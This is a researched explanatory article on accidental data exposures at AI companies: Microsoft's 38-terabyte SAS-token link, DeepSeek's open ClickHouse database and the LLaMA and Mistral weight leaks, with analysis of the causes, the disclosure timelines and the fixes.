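# Accidental exposures of AI lab data: Microsoft's 38-terabyte leak and DeepSeek's open database

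## What AI companies store and how it becomes public by accident

An accidental data exposure happens when an organization's own settings let outsiders reach files that it meant to keep private. In September 2023 the cloud security firm Wiz disclosed that AI researchers at Microsoft had published a web link that gave access to 38 terabytes of internal data, including backups of two employees' computers. In January 2025 Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database containing secret keys and users' chats on the open internet with no password.

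Both exposures came from misconfigurations, which are settings that grant more access than their owners intended. The software itself worked as designed. The harm such a mistake can do depends on what the company stores on its servers.

### What an AI company keeps online

The most expensive thing an AI company stores is usually its model. A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts text well. These numbers are the result of the company's spending on chips, data and research. RAND (2024), an American research organization that interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

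A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan for the calculations that use the weights, and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). The thief can then run the model anywhere, and the developer can't restrict or monitor it.

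Some companies publish their weights and need to protect only the other things they store. The model card for DeepSeek's V4 models, for example, places the weights and code under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and change them.

AI companies also store training data, source code, user logs and internal messages. Training data is the text, images and other material that a model learns from. Developers scrape much of it from public sites or buy it, so it tends to be less exclusive than the weights. Source code runs the training and serves the finished model to customers, and it contains many of the techniques that put one lab ahead of another. User logs record what people typed and what the model answered. They can be more sensitive than the company's own papers, because people ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' unreleased products. Employees' messages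 to each other are often candid and sometimes contain passwords.

That password is an example of a secret, a security term for any password, private key or access token that lets its holder into a system. Secrets take up almost no space and are common in code, settings files and backups. A modest exposure can grow if it includes one, because a stranger who finds it may be able to get into a second system whose own settings were correct.

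Companies often store these different kinds of material together, which makes them harder to protect. In the Microsoft case, image-recognition models intended for the public shared a storage account with disk backups containing passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 messages from Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. In The Record's *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations*, Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak says such mistakes are hard to monitor because AI teams need to move huge amounts of data, share it with colleagues and contribute to public projects.

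### The size of a model, and why nobody can recall a copy

The size of a set of weights is, near enough, the number of parameters times the number of bytes that store each one. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters. If each takes 16 bits, or two bytes, a common format for trained weights, the sum is:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

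A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter, or 500 gigabytes at half a byte. Storing the parameters less precisely is called quantization, and it makes a model cheaper to run but usually reduces its quality somewhat.

A two-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and the 38 terabytes in Microsoft's storage account could have held 19 copies of it. RAND considers the large size of frontier models helpful to defenders because large transfers are easier to notice or block, but size helps less when nobody is watching the outgoing traffic. At 220 megabytes per second, a speed one person reported when downloading a leaked Meta model, 2 terabytes takes about two and a half hours to download.

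A developer can't disable leaked weights the way it can change a leaked password. The weights run without any connection to the developer, and anyone who has the file can make identical copies. The developer can ask websites to take copies down, but that doesn't affect copies on private disks.

### Two models that did get out

By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked and could not be taken back. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from Mistral.

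Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which at two bytes each comes to 130 gigabytes. Meta let approved researchers and government organizations have the model, as Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported. On March 3, a week after the company began taking requests, a torrent of it appeared on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*, a copy of a report by The Verge. (A torrent is a download in which users pass pieces of a file to one another, so no central server can switch it off.)

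An independent AI researcher, who posted the transcript of an interview with The Verge under the username shawwn (2023), described downloading the leaked LLaMA model by torrent. The download was going to take more than 16 hours, so while waiting he looked through the files that had already arrived. He found a working download link, apparently the personal link that Meta had sent to whoever leaked the model. It fetched LLaMA directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. He posted about it online, and within two hours Meta shut the link off. About 90 minutes later he had a full copy up on another company's storage service.

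Most likely, an approved recipient passed the model on. This is shawwn's inference from the link, but a reasonable one, and he thought Meta could identify the person by matching the link against its records. That would explain the original leak without any misconfiguration. However, the link worked for anyone who had it, approved or not, and strangers briefly used it to download the model from Meta's own servers after the torrent was already circulating.

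Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, thought Meta should have foreseen the leak. In a June 2023 letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they asked Mark Zuckerberg what safeguards the company had used and wrote that open models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors." Fortune reported that Meta said it would not give up its open research practices.

Around January 28, 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a leaked Mistral model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. In most early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it.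 VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* quotes him describing the files as a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2 and had distributed "quite openly." A watermark is a hidden mark that helps a developer recognize its own model, but it can't bring leaked files back. Mensch doesn't seem to have tried very hard to recover them. He left a comment under the post suggesting that the uploader might consider attribution.

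This model was also leaked by someone with permission to use it, and Mensch did not mention a misconfigured setting in his explanation. So the two best-known leaks of leading models both came from people whom the developers or their customers had trusted. This is some evidence that trusted people are a risk to weights, but two cases are very few, and a spy who quietly copied a model would not have posted it publicly, so thefts of that kind may be unknown.

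### How a setting opens a door

News stories often use "leak," "breach" and "exposure" interchangeably. An exposure means outsiders could reach the data, whether or not anyone is known to have taken it. A breach, in the narrower sense, means somebody got in without permission, though European data-protection law also uses the word for accidental disclosure. Theft means somebody took a copy to keep or use. The cases of LLaMA and the Mistral model fit none of these definitions neatly. "Leak" describes them best, because an insider or customer handed over files they already had.

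Someone can steal exposed data without the owner noticing, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The owner can find out only if the system kept records of who connected and what they downloaded. A company's statement that it found "no evidence" of misuse is therefore hard to assess without knowing how complete its records were.

Two kinds of misconfiguration matter for Microsoft and DeepSeek.

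Microsoft exposed its data through a link that granted too much access. Cloud storage services let a customer create a web address that carries its own permission, so anyone who has the address can get in without an account or a password. The person creating the link decides how much it covers, from one file to everything in the account, whether the holder can only read files or also change and delete them, and when the link expires. A link with the broadest settings still works, and colleagues who use it to get the file they wanted have no reason to suspect that it also opens the rest. Microsoft's link contained a SAS token, a signed string that in this case granted access to an entire storage account.

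DeepSeek's database, which ran on software called ClickHouse, was open to the internet without a login, so strangers could send it commands. Databases, dashboards and internal tools run on servers, where each accepts connections at a numbered port, a bit like an extension on an office telephone line. Many of them will run without a password if nobody sets one. That may do little harm on a closed network, because only colleagues can connect. But if somebody also makes the port reachable from outside, perhaps for testing, anyone can connect and send the database commands as if they worked at the company.

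The standard precaution against both exposures is least privilege, the rule that a person, program or link gets only the access its task needs. A link for downloading one model should give read-only access to that model and expire when the download is no longer offered. A database that only the company's own programs use doesn't need to be reachable from the public internet. Violations are easy to miss because overly broad access doesn't stop anything from working, whereas overly tight access quickly draws complaints.

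### Who finds the mistakes

An open database is easy to find even if its owner never advertised the address. IPv4, the older and still very common kind of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion combinations, and a single fast machine can try one port on all of them in about an hour. Some companies scan the whole range continually and sell access to a searchable index of what responded.

Storage links are too long to guess, so searchers look for places where people have published them, such as websites, mobile apps and code on GitHub, the site where programmers share their work. Like many kinds of secret, the links follow a recognizable pattern, so a program can find them in large amounts of text. Wiz was scanning for misconfigured storage when it found a Microsoft project on GitHub with such a link in its instructions for downloading models. Criminals and intelligence services can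 run the same searches and have no reason to tell the owner what they find.

Wiz follows coordinated disclosure, a convention under which the finder reports a problem privately and publishes only after the owner has fixed it. Publishing first would lead attackers to the open data. Wiz reported the Microsoft link on June 22, 2023. Microsoft disabled it two days later and finished its internal investigation on August 16. Wiz published on September 18, 88 days after reporting the link.

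The convention protects the data, but it also means that the public account usually comes from two interested parties. The company would like the incident to sound small. Wiz sells software that detects this sort of mistake, and its post about Microsoft tells customers which Wiz features find such links. Microsoft confirmed the central facts to The Record, saying that the link was too permissive and exposed backups and messages, but that no customer data was involved. Wiz's commercial interest is more likely to affect how it presents the incident. Its post treats the case as an example of the new risks that come with AI, although any team that shares files from cloud storage could have made the same error. That framing is partly justified, because AI researchers handle unusually large amounts of data and often publish some of it.

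Wiz also now belongs to Google, which agreed in March 2025 to buy it for $32 billion in cash (Google, 2025) and closed the deal on March 11, 2026. Wiz is joining Google's cloud business and keeping its own brand (Google, 2026). Google competes with Microsoft in cloud computing and with both Microsoft and DeepSeek in AI. Wiz was an independent firm when it published its findings on those two companies, before it signed the deal, but since March 2026 it has published about AI companies as a subsidiary of one of their competitors.

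## Microsoft's link to a whole storage account, 2020 to 2023

Microsoft researchers published the link so that other people could build on an experiment. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied image-recognition models trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a model. These models are less accurate than ordinary ones on their original task, but the team found that they often do better when adapted to a new one. The public GitHub repository robust-models-transfer held the code and a link for downloading the trained models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

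According to Wiz's timeline, the link's SAS token first appeared on GitHub on July 20, 2020, and was due to expire on October 5, 2021. On October 6, the day after it expired, someone moved the expiry date to October 6, 2051. Perhaps a reader had complained that the download no longer worked, and a 30-year link meant nobody would have to deal with that again. Microsoft revoked the link on June 24, 2023, two days after Wiz reported it, and published its own account on September 18, the same day as Wiz. (Some press reports have the dates wrong. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Addresses Misconfigured Token Exposing 38TB of Microsoft Data* (2023), for example, gives October 5, 2021 as the day the token first went up.)

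The repository contained a SAS link for almost three years, but not necessarily one that exposed all 38 terabytes the whole time. Wiz described the storage account as it was in June 2023, and neither company said when the employees' backups were added to it. Wiz also didn't say whether the token had the same permissions before October 2021 as after.

### How an account SAS token works

Suppose a lab has an Azure storage account called birdlab. One container, which is roughly a folder, holds models for the public, and another holds payroll records. A researcher wants outsiders to be able to download the models, so he creates an account SAS token and publishes a web address that ends with it. The token is a line of text like this (the values are invented):

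`ss=b&srt=sco&sp=rwdl&se=2051-10-06&sig=9fK2xT...`

| Part | What it sets |
|---|---|
| `ss=b` | Scope: the account's file storage |
| `srt=sco` | Scope: the storage service itself, its containers and the files in them |
| `sp=rwdl` | Permissions: read, write, delete and list |
| `se=2051-10-06` | Expiry date |
| `sig=9fK2xT...` | Signature, which shows that the creator had the account key |

Nothing in this line mentions the models, so anyone who has the token can open the payroll records too.

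The account key is a secret that gives full control of the storage account. When the researcher creates the token, his browser fetches the key and uses it to compute the signature from the other parts of the token. The method, called HMAC-SHA256, combines text with a secret key to produce a short code that nobody can work out without the key. When a visitor uses the link, Azure repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and lets the visitor in if the codes match. If the visitor has changed "read" to "write," or 2024 to 2051, the codes won't match. So changing the expiry date in October 2021 meant signing a new token, and whoever signed it could have chosen narrower permissions then.

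The user's own computer signs the token, and Azure receives no copy until somebody uses it. An administrator therefore has no list of tokens to check, and the storage account still appears completely private. Even when a token is used, the customer gets a detailed record only if they have already turned on logging for that storage account, which costs extra.

This also makes a token hard to cancel, because Azure has no entry to delete. The owner has to change the account key, which disables every token signed with the old key, including those in legitimate use.

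Microsoft (2023) pointed out in its account of the incident that SAS also allows finer control without changing the key. A token can refer to a stored access policy, a rule kept on Azure's servers, and removing the rule disables the token. But account SAS tokens can't use stored access policies, according to Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature*, and Wiz identified the token in the repository as an account SAS token.

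### What the link granted and what it exposed

People who wanted the models needed very little of the access they got.

| | Needed to download the models | Granted by the link |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The model files | Everything in the storage account |
| Actions | Read | Read, overwrite and delete |
| Duration | As long as Microsoft offered the download | Until October 2051 |

Hugging Face's *robust-imagenet-models / resnet18_l2_eps0.ckpt* lists one of the smaller models at 93.6 megabytes. A researcher who wanted only that file got access to about 400,000 times as much data.

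The most sensitive material Wiz described was in the two employees' computer backups, which contained keys, passwords (some for Microsoft services) and more than 30,000 Teams messages. The messages came from 359 employees because the chat histories included what colleagues had written. Microsoft said the two employees had since left the company.

Neither company said what the rest of the 38 terabytes was. Two ordinary workstations would hold much less, so most of it was probably something else, perhaps research data.

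### Replacing the models with malicious ones

The link also put people outside Microsoft at risk, because it let visitors change files. An attacker could have downloaded one of the public models, added code and uploaded the file again under the same name. Researchers who followed the instructions on GitHub would then have downloaded the altered file from Microsoft's storage and run the attacker's code when they loaded it. The model might still have recognized images as well as before.

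A model file can do this if it uses pickle, a common way of saving data from Python programs. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding the data, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that download and start another program.

Wiz was right about this danger but seems to have named the wrong software. It attributed the .ckpt (checkpoint) model files to TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, but the models appear to come from PyTorch, a rival library. Their architectures include several from Torchvision, PyTorch's collection of image models. Two of the paper's authors, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, had helped write a training library called Robustness. The sample code in Madry Lab's *robustness package* imports PyTorch as "ch," and the lab's *robustness.train module* describes checkpoints that users load with "ch.load." The files are no safer if they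 came from PyTorch, because its loading function used pickle by default in 2023.

Neither Microsoft nor Wiz reported finding an altered model. Microsoft did not mention in its post that the link let visitors overwrite files, or say whether it had checked the models for changes. Wiz exaggerated when it wrote that malicious code would have infected every user who trusted the repository. The code would have reached only people who downloaded and loaded a model after an attacker replaced it.

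Hadi Salman, the paper's lead author, uploaded the models to Hugging Face on July 7, 2023, according to the file history of Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023). Wiz says the token on GitHub was replaced the same day. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for each of these files, a fingerprint that changes if the contents change. Users can use the hash to check that a download matches what Salman uploaded, but not whether someone had tampered with the file before then.

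PyTorch has since made loading safer. It already had a safer mode, which accepts only an approved list of data types and functions, but users had to ask for it. That mode became the default in version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) announced on January 29, 2025. In the forum post *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki called the old default "inherently unsafe" and cited a case at the Chinese company ByteDance, where an intern attacked large training runs partly by putting malicious code in model checkpoints.

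The safer mode has had serious flaws of its own. In PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, an attacker could run code on a user's computer even with the mode on, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. A second flaw, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) and fixed in version 2.10.0, let a malicious checkpoint corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. Users can also switch the safer mode off, and people with old checkpoints have a reason to, because files that contain more than plain arrays of numbers may not load otherwise.

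A better solution is a file format that cannot run code. Hugging Face developed one, Safetensors, for sharing weights. Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

### Was Azure at fault?

Wiz, which sells a product that searches for such tokens, put much of the blame on Azure. It considers account SAS tokens unsafe for sharing files outside a company because administrators can't list them or cancel them individually, and users can set expiry dates decades away. Microsoft blamed a researcher's mistake and wrote that there was "no security issue or vulnerability within Azure Storage or the SAS token feature."

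These claims are compatible. Azure enforced the permissions someone at Microsoft had chosen, so there was no vulnerability in the usual sense. But a feature can work as designed and still make a serious mistake easy to commit and hard to notice. Microsoft built this feature and employs many security specialists, yet it left such a token in public for years. Microsoft also knew the design could help intruders. TechRepublic's *White Hat Hackers Discover Microsoft Leak of 38TB of Internal Data* quotes a Microsoft security post from September 7, 2023, 11 days before the disclosure, warning that attackers may create powerful, long-lived SAS tokens to keep their access.

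Microsoft advised customers to give each token only the permissions it needs and to let it expire within an hour. That is good general advice, but a download link in a public repository has to work for longer than an hour. Wiz's suggestion to keep public files in a separate storage account fits this case better. A carelessly configured link to such an account would have exposed only the models, although strangers could still have replaced them if the link had write permission.

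Microsoft's account of the incident also omitted the amount of data, how long the link had been public, and the passwords and keys that Wiz found in the backups. It described the exposed information as unique to the two former employees and their workstations, which is hard to reconcile with the presence of messages from 359 people.

Microsoft said the exposure put no other internal services at risk. This could be true even though the backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, because the passwords might have been out of date or the company might have closed the two employees' accounts when they left. Microsoft didn't explain the basis for its statement, so outsiders can't check it.

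It is also unclear whether anyone besides Wiz got in. Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, said that "practically anyone" could have found and exploited the data, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data*. A Microsoft spokesperson told the same outlet that the company's investigation "did not identify any other unintended access." But by default, Azure keeps only aggregated figures on storage activity, for up to 93 days. Unless Microsoft had turned on detailed logging for this account, its investigators could have looked back only to about March 2023, though the link had been on GitHub since July 2020. Microsoft did not say in its post whether it had.

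### The alert that Microsoft dismissed

Microsoft disclosed that its own scanner had detected the exact link that Wiz later reported. The scanner regularly rescans the full history of all public repositories belonging to Microsoft and its affiliates. But the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft did not say when this happened or whether a person or a program made the mistake.

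This weakens Wiz's argument somewhat. Azure could not list the token, but a program searching public code could find it, and Wiz itself recommends such searches. Microsoft had the warning it needed but didn't act on it.

That might have happened because a SAS link in download instructions looks deliberate. This one was, but its permissions were wrong, and a reviewer would have had to check those separately. False alarms are also common enough to wear people down. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* says that too many of them make alerts harder to trust, and describes using a language model to filter them out.

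Microsoft said it had fixed the cause of the error. The check it provides for GitHub's scanning service had flagged SAS links to sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys. Microsoft extended it to any SAS token with overly generous permissions or an overly long life. Microsoft also wrote that the system that scans its own repositories was now confirmed to be properly reporting "all over-provisioned SAS tokens."

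### The same mistake in PC Manager

In 2023, the security firm Trend Micro found more of these tokens in download links for PC Manager, a Microsoft program that cleans up and speeds up Windows computers. It published its findings in April 2025.

One link was in a public GitHub repository that supplies WinGet, Microsoft's command-line tool for installing programs. Its token let anyone read, write, delete and list the files in a 384-gigabyte container, which probably held many releases of PC Manager. The other link was behind the download button on PC Manager's official website, and its token gave the same permissions over a second container of about 127 gigabytes. Both tokens were more limited than the one in robust-models-transfer because each opened a single container and expired in March 2024. But an attacker could have used them to replace a program that people install because they trust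 Microsoft.

WinGet checks each download's hash against the one listed in the repository, so it would have warned users that a fake installer didn't match, though they could have installed it anyway. Trend Micro considered the website link more dangerous. Some releases of PC Manager also updated themselves by default, so a malicious version could have spread to existing users. But an attacker could not have given a fake installer Microsoft's digital signature, because the storage account contained no signing certificates. Trend Micro did not report any such attack.

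Trend Micro traced the tokens in the WinGet repository back to November 4, 2022. The one it analyzed in detail belonged to an installer with September 18, 2023 in its file name, the same day that Microsoft declared its scanner fixed. The token expired exactly 180 days after that date, so someone probably signed it that day. The scanner may have missed it because the link began with PC Manager's web address instead of Azure's usual one. Trend Micro advises defenders to search for the parts of the token itself, because the address in front of it can vary. Alternatively, the scanner may have caught the token, but nobody had dealt with the alert yet.

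Microsoft first replaced the website's token with a read-only one and later sent users to its app store instead. It also removed the tokens from the WinGet repository.

### Azure's guidance in 2026

Azure still supports account SAS tokens in 2026, but Microsoft recommends using Microsoft Entra ID instead. Entra ID checks the identity of the person or program requesting a file, so a stranger can't get in just by finding a link. For customers who need a SAS token, Microsoft recommends a user delegation SAS, which the creator makes by signing in with an Entra account. This token doesn't depend on the account key and lasts at most seven days.

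Microsoft also recommends that customers disallow Shared Key authorization. A storage account with that setting rejects requests that rely on the account key, including any made with an account SAS token, so the link in robust-models-transfer would not have worked. In 2023 Microsoft said it was working to build its best practices into the default settings for storage accounts, but customers still have to disallow Shared Key themselves.

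## DeepSeek's database without a password, January 2025

DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025, mostly because of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek said it cost far less to build. By January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store. Technology shares fell around the world, Satter reported in the Reuters story *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*.

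This attention led Wiz to examine DeepSeek's internet-facing systems. Wiz published its findings on January 29. It had found the database earlier that month, according to CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet*, but Wiz's post doesn't give the day.

### How Wiz found it

Wiz first listed DeepSeek's subdomains, the names a company puts in front of its main web address for different services. It found about 30 that anyone could reach. Most looked harmless, such as those for the chatbot, a page showing whether the service was working, and instructions for programmers.

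Websites normally use ports 80 and 443. When Wiz tried other ports, it found 8123 and 9000 open on two subdomains, called "oauth2callback" and "dev." Database engineers would recognize those numbers, because they are the usual ports for ClickHouse. Port 8123 takes queries over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, and port 9000 takes them in ClickHouse's own format, as Altinity's *ClickHouse® Networking, Part 1* (2019) explains. (Altinity is a company that helps customers run ClickHouse.)

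Wiz needed only a web browser to get in. Every ClickHouse server with an open HTTP port has a built-in web page, at the path /play, where a visitor can type a query and read the result. Wiz opened this page on DeepSeek's server and ran `SHOW TABLES`, which lists the tables in a database. The server returned the list without requiring a password. Wiz says it found the database within minutes of starting.

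"Dev" usually stands for "development" and refers to a system where programmers try things out. If this was a test system, that might explain why nobody had set a password, but the chats in it seem to have come from real users of DeepSeek's free assistant.

### What the logs contained

ClickHouse, which the Russian internet company Yandex originally developed, is popular for storing logs, the running records of what a program does. Large services produce huge numbers of log entries, and engineers want quick answers to questions such as how many requests failed in the past hour. ClickHouse stores each column of a table separately, so it can answer that question by reading the times and error codes and skipping the long text.

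Logs collect sensitive material because engineers need detail to work out why something failed. The easiest way to get it is to record the whole request. An entry might look like this (the values are invented):

`2025-01-14 09:12:44 | chat-api | key=sk-7Qd2... | "Can my landlord keep my deposit?"`

The engineer probably wanted the time and the name of the service. But the entry also contains the user's question and an API key, a secret that a program sends with each request to show that it is allowed to use the service. If many services write to the same table, the table gradually becomes a copy of much of the data that passes through the company, and people may not think to protect it as carefully as the main user database. Engineers can avoid this by having programs remove secrets and users' text before writing the entry.

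DeepSeek's table was called log_stream and had more than a million entries. Wiz described five of its columns:

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Time of the entry, from January 6, 2025 onward |
| `span_name` | References to DeepSeek's internal API endpoints, the addresses where its programs take requests |
| `string.values` | The log text, including chats, API keys and details of the backend (the systems behind the chatbot) |
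| `_service` | The DeepSeek service that produced the entry |
| `_source` | Where the request came from, with more chats and API keys, and the layout of folders on the server |

The chats and keys were in plaintext, so anyone who opened the table could read them.

One message can produce several entries as it moves through different services, and many entries may have contained no chat, so a million entries doesn't mean a million conversations. Wiz did not say how many keys or how many people's chats it found. According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, the prompts Wiz saw were in Chinese, though Wiz thought there might be some in other languages.

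It's also unclear whose keys they were. Silicon UK describes them as users' keys, which would let a thief use DeepSeek's models at a customer's expense. Wiz writes only of "API Keys" and "API Secrets," which could include keys that DeepSeek's own services used with one another. Those would probably be more dangerous because they might give access to other internal systems.

The date of the oldest entry doesn't show when the exposure began. DeepSeek may have started this table on January 6 and opened the port later, or the port may have been open for months while the system deleted old logs. Wiz blamed security lapses like this one on how fast companies are adopting AI. That may be part of the explanation, but the logs began two weeks before DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, so DeepSeek could have made the mistake before the rush of new users.

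### What Wiz did not test

Wiz wrote that the database "allowed full control over database operations" and could have let an attacker go deeper into DeepSeek's systems. Wiz said that, for ethical reasons, it ran no intrusive queries beyond enumeration (listing what is there). It must have looked at some entries too, since it described their contents. It did not report trying to change or delete anything, read other files on the server, or use any of the keys.

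Wiz's claim of "full control" is partly an inference, because ClickHouse lets an owner limit what each user may do, and a visitor who can list tables can't necessarily delete them. The claim is probably right, though, since the /play page accepted any query a visitor typed, and a company that hasn't set a password is unlikely to have carefully restricted the account's rights.

The claim about files is weaker. Wiz warned that, depending on DeepSeek's configuration, an attacker might be able to take passwords and company documents from the server with the query `SELECT * FROM file('filename')`. This function can read and write files, but it looks for them in one folder, normally `/var/lib/clickhouse/user_files/`, according to ClickHouse's reference page *file*. The documentation for a related function is more explicit that, on a server, ClickHouse accepts only paths within that folder.

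With the usual settings, a stranger could have read only what somebody had put in that folder. An attacker could have read more only if DeepSeek had chosen a much broader folder or if the attacker had found a flaw in ClickHouse. Wiz's phrase "depending on their ClickHouse configuration" covers this, but readers could easily miss how much depends on it. CyberScoop called the attack theoretical.

The keys were a more plausible way into other systems. An attacker could have copied them from the logs and tried each one, whatever the settings on the ClickHouse server. Wiz could not have tested this route without using someone else's secrets. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether any of the keys would have worked.

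Wiz did not report finding any model weights in the database, and DeepSeek had published R1's anyway.

### Which default settings keep strangers out

Altinity found that a fresh installation of ClickHouse in 2019 accepted connections only from programs on the same machine. To reach it from another machine, an administrator had to edit a setting called `listen_host`. Changing it to 0.0.0.0 made the server accept connections on every network the machine belonged to, including any added later.

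The login was easier to get wrong because ClickHouse comes with a user named "default," which in January 2025 could log in without a password. Passwords in the settings file can still be blank. ClickHouse's *Users and Roles Settings* warns that letting a user connect from any network is insecure unless a firewall is properly configured or the server isn't directly connected to the internet.

Many people run ClickHouse through Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any machine. A database in Docker starts out on a private network inside the machine. An administrator can make it available outside by adding a few characters to the command that starts it, which connect one of the machine's ports to the database. In early 2025, that could be enough to let strangers log in if no firewall blocked them.

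Altinity thinks this happened to DeepSeek because it deployed the database with Docker Compose, a tool for starting several such packages together. Altinity knows the software well and its guess is reasonable, but Wiz did not say how DeepSeek had set up the server. Altinity also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it wrote that its own tool for managing ClickHouse had long blocked such access.

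ClickHouse responded quickly to the news by turning off network access for the default user in five releases, including two older ones with long-term support, according to Altinity. In the current Docker version, the default user can connect only from the same machine unless somebody sets a password. Administrators can restore the old behavior with an option that skips the user setup, according to ClickHouse's guide.

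This is a better response than a documentation warning because it protects people who never read the documentation. Microsoft still leaves the equivalent change in Azure to its customers. The ClickHouse change does not excuse DeepSeek, which was running a service for millions of people. A basic scan of its own addresses would have found the open ports, as Wiz's scan did.

### How DeepSeek closed the database

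Wiz tried to tell DeepSeek privately before publishing, as coordinated disclosure requires, but at first didn't know whom to contact. DeepSeek was a young company and reportedly had no public relations staff. So Wiz sent the details to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, Silicon UK reported. This had some risk, because each extra recipient would also know where to find an open database, but waiting for the right contact would have left it open longer.

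Nobody at DeepSeek replied, but somebody there had almost certainly read one of the messages, because the database was soon closed to outsiders. Silicon UK reported that this happened within half an hour, Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Reuters it took "less than an hour," and CyberScoop wrote "within hours." Microsoft's link was set to expire in 2051, but an open port has no expiry date, so the database might otherwise have stayed open until someone happened to notice.

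Closing the database did not disable any keys that someone had already copied. DeepSeek would have had to replace those, and Wiz did not report whether it did.

Luttwak believed that other people had also found the database, because it was so easy to find. He has a good point, since scanning for open ports is routine and many people were interested in DeepSeek that month, some of them hostile. But a scanner can record that a port is open without anyone reading the tables behind it. That same week, DeepSeek said that "large-scale malicious attacks" were making it hard to register new users, CyberScoop reported. No source connects those attacks to the database.

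No public evidence shows whether anyone else took data. DeepSeek's own records might settle the question, but if a visitor had full control of the database, any records kept there might not be trustworthy.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters and did not respond to CyberScoop. Microsoft had confirmed the main facts of its exposure, but the public description of what was in DeepSeek's database comes from Wiz, with press reports repeating it, and outsiders can't check the contents now. Wiz did publish a screenshot of the list of tables, and DeepSeek shut the database quickly, which suggests that the company also took the problem seriously.

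### What regulators did

Italy blocked DeepSeek on January 30, the day after Wiz published its findings, but the timing alone doesn't show that the exposure was the reason. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, links the exposure to inquiries by Italian and Australian regulators.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began questioning DeepSeek on January 28, before Wiz published its findings, so the published findings could not have prompted the inquiry. The Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. It also asked what DeepSeek used to train its models. Its notice announcing these questions, *AI* (2025), gave the company 20 days to answer.

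DeepSeek replied within two days that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this completely insufficient and, in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, ordered two DeepSeek companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing, to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the reply as the reason for the block and says the regulator also opened an investigation.

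DeepSeek's position bears on whether it had to report the exposure. European law generally requires a company to report a breach of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. DeepSeek had no such duty if the law did not apply to it. If the law did apply, the duty would depend partly on whether the logs contained Europeans' chats, and Wiz reported seeing only Chinese ones.

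DeepSeek users' chats became public again in July 2026, this time because Google had indexed conversations for which users had created public links with the "Share" button, according to *Переписки с DeepSeek оказались в открытом доступе. Как пользователям обезопасить себя* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Российская газета. The article reported no confirmation that anyone had hacked DeepSeek or got into private chats. Many of the users probably expected that only the people they sent the link to would read their conversations.

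## Whether such mistakes put model weights at risk

Nobody has shown that Microsoft or DeepSeek exposed the secret weights of a leading model. Microsoft was giving away the models it meant to share through its link, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models. The rest of the 38 terabytes could have included unpublished research models, but that is a guess.

Mistakes like these could still put weights at risk indirectly, if a stranger used one as a step toward a model that the company keeps somewhere else. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights helps test this idea because it lists 38 routes a thief could take, from bribing an employee to a military takeover. RAND included routes that only bring an attacker closer to the weights, since a real theft would probably combine several.

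### Four routes that match the two cases

| Route in RAND's list | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | Passwords and private keys in the backups | API keys in the logs |
| Incorrect configuration | A link that opened the whole storage account | A database open to the internet |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | Copies of two work computers in shared storage | Copies of users' chats in the logs |
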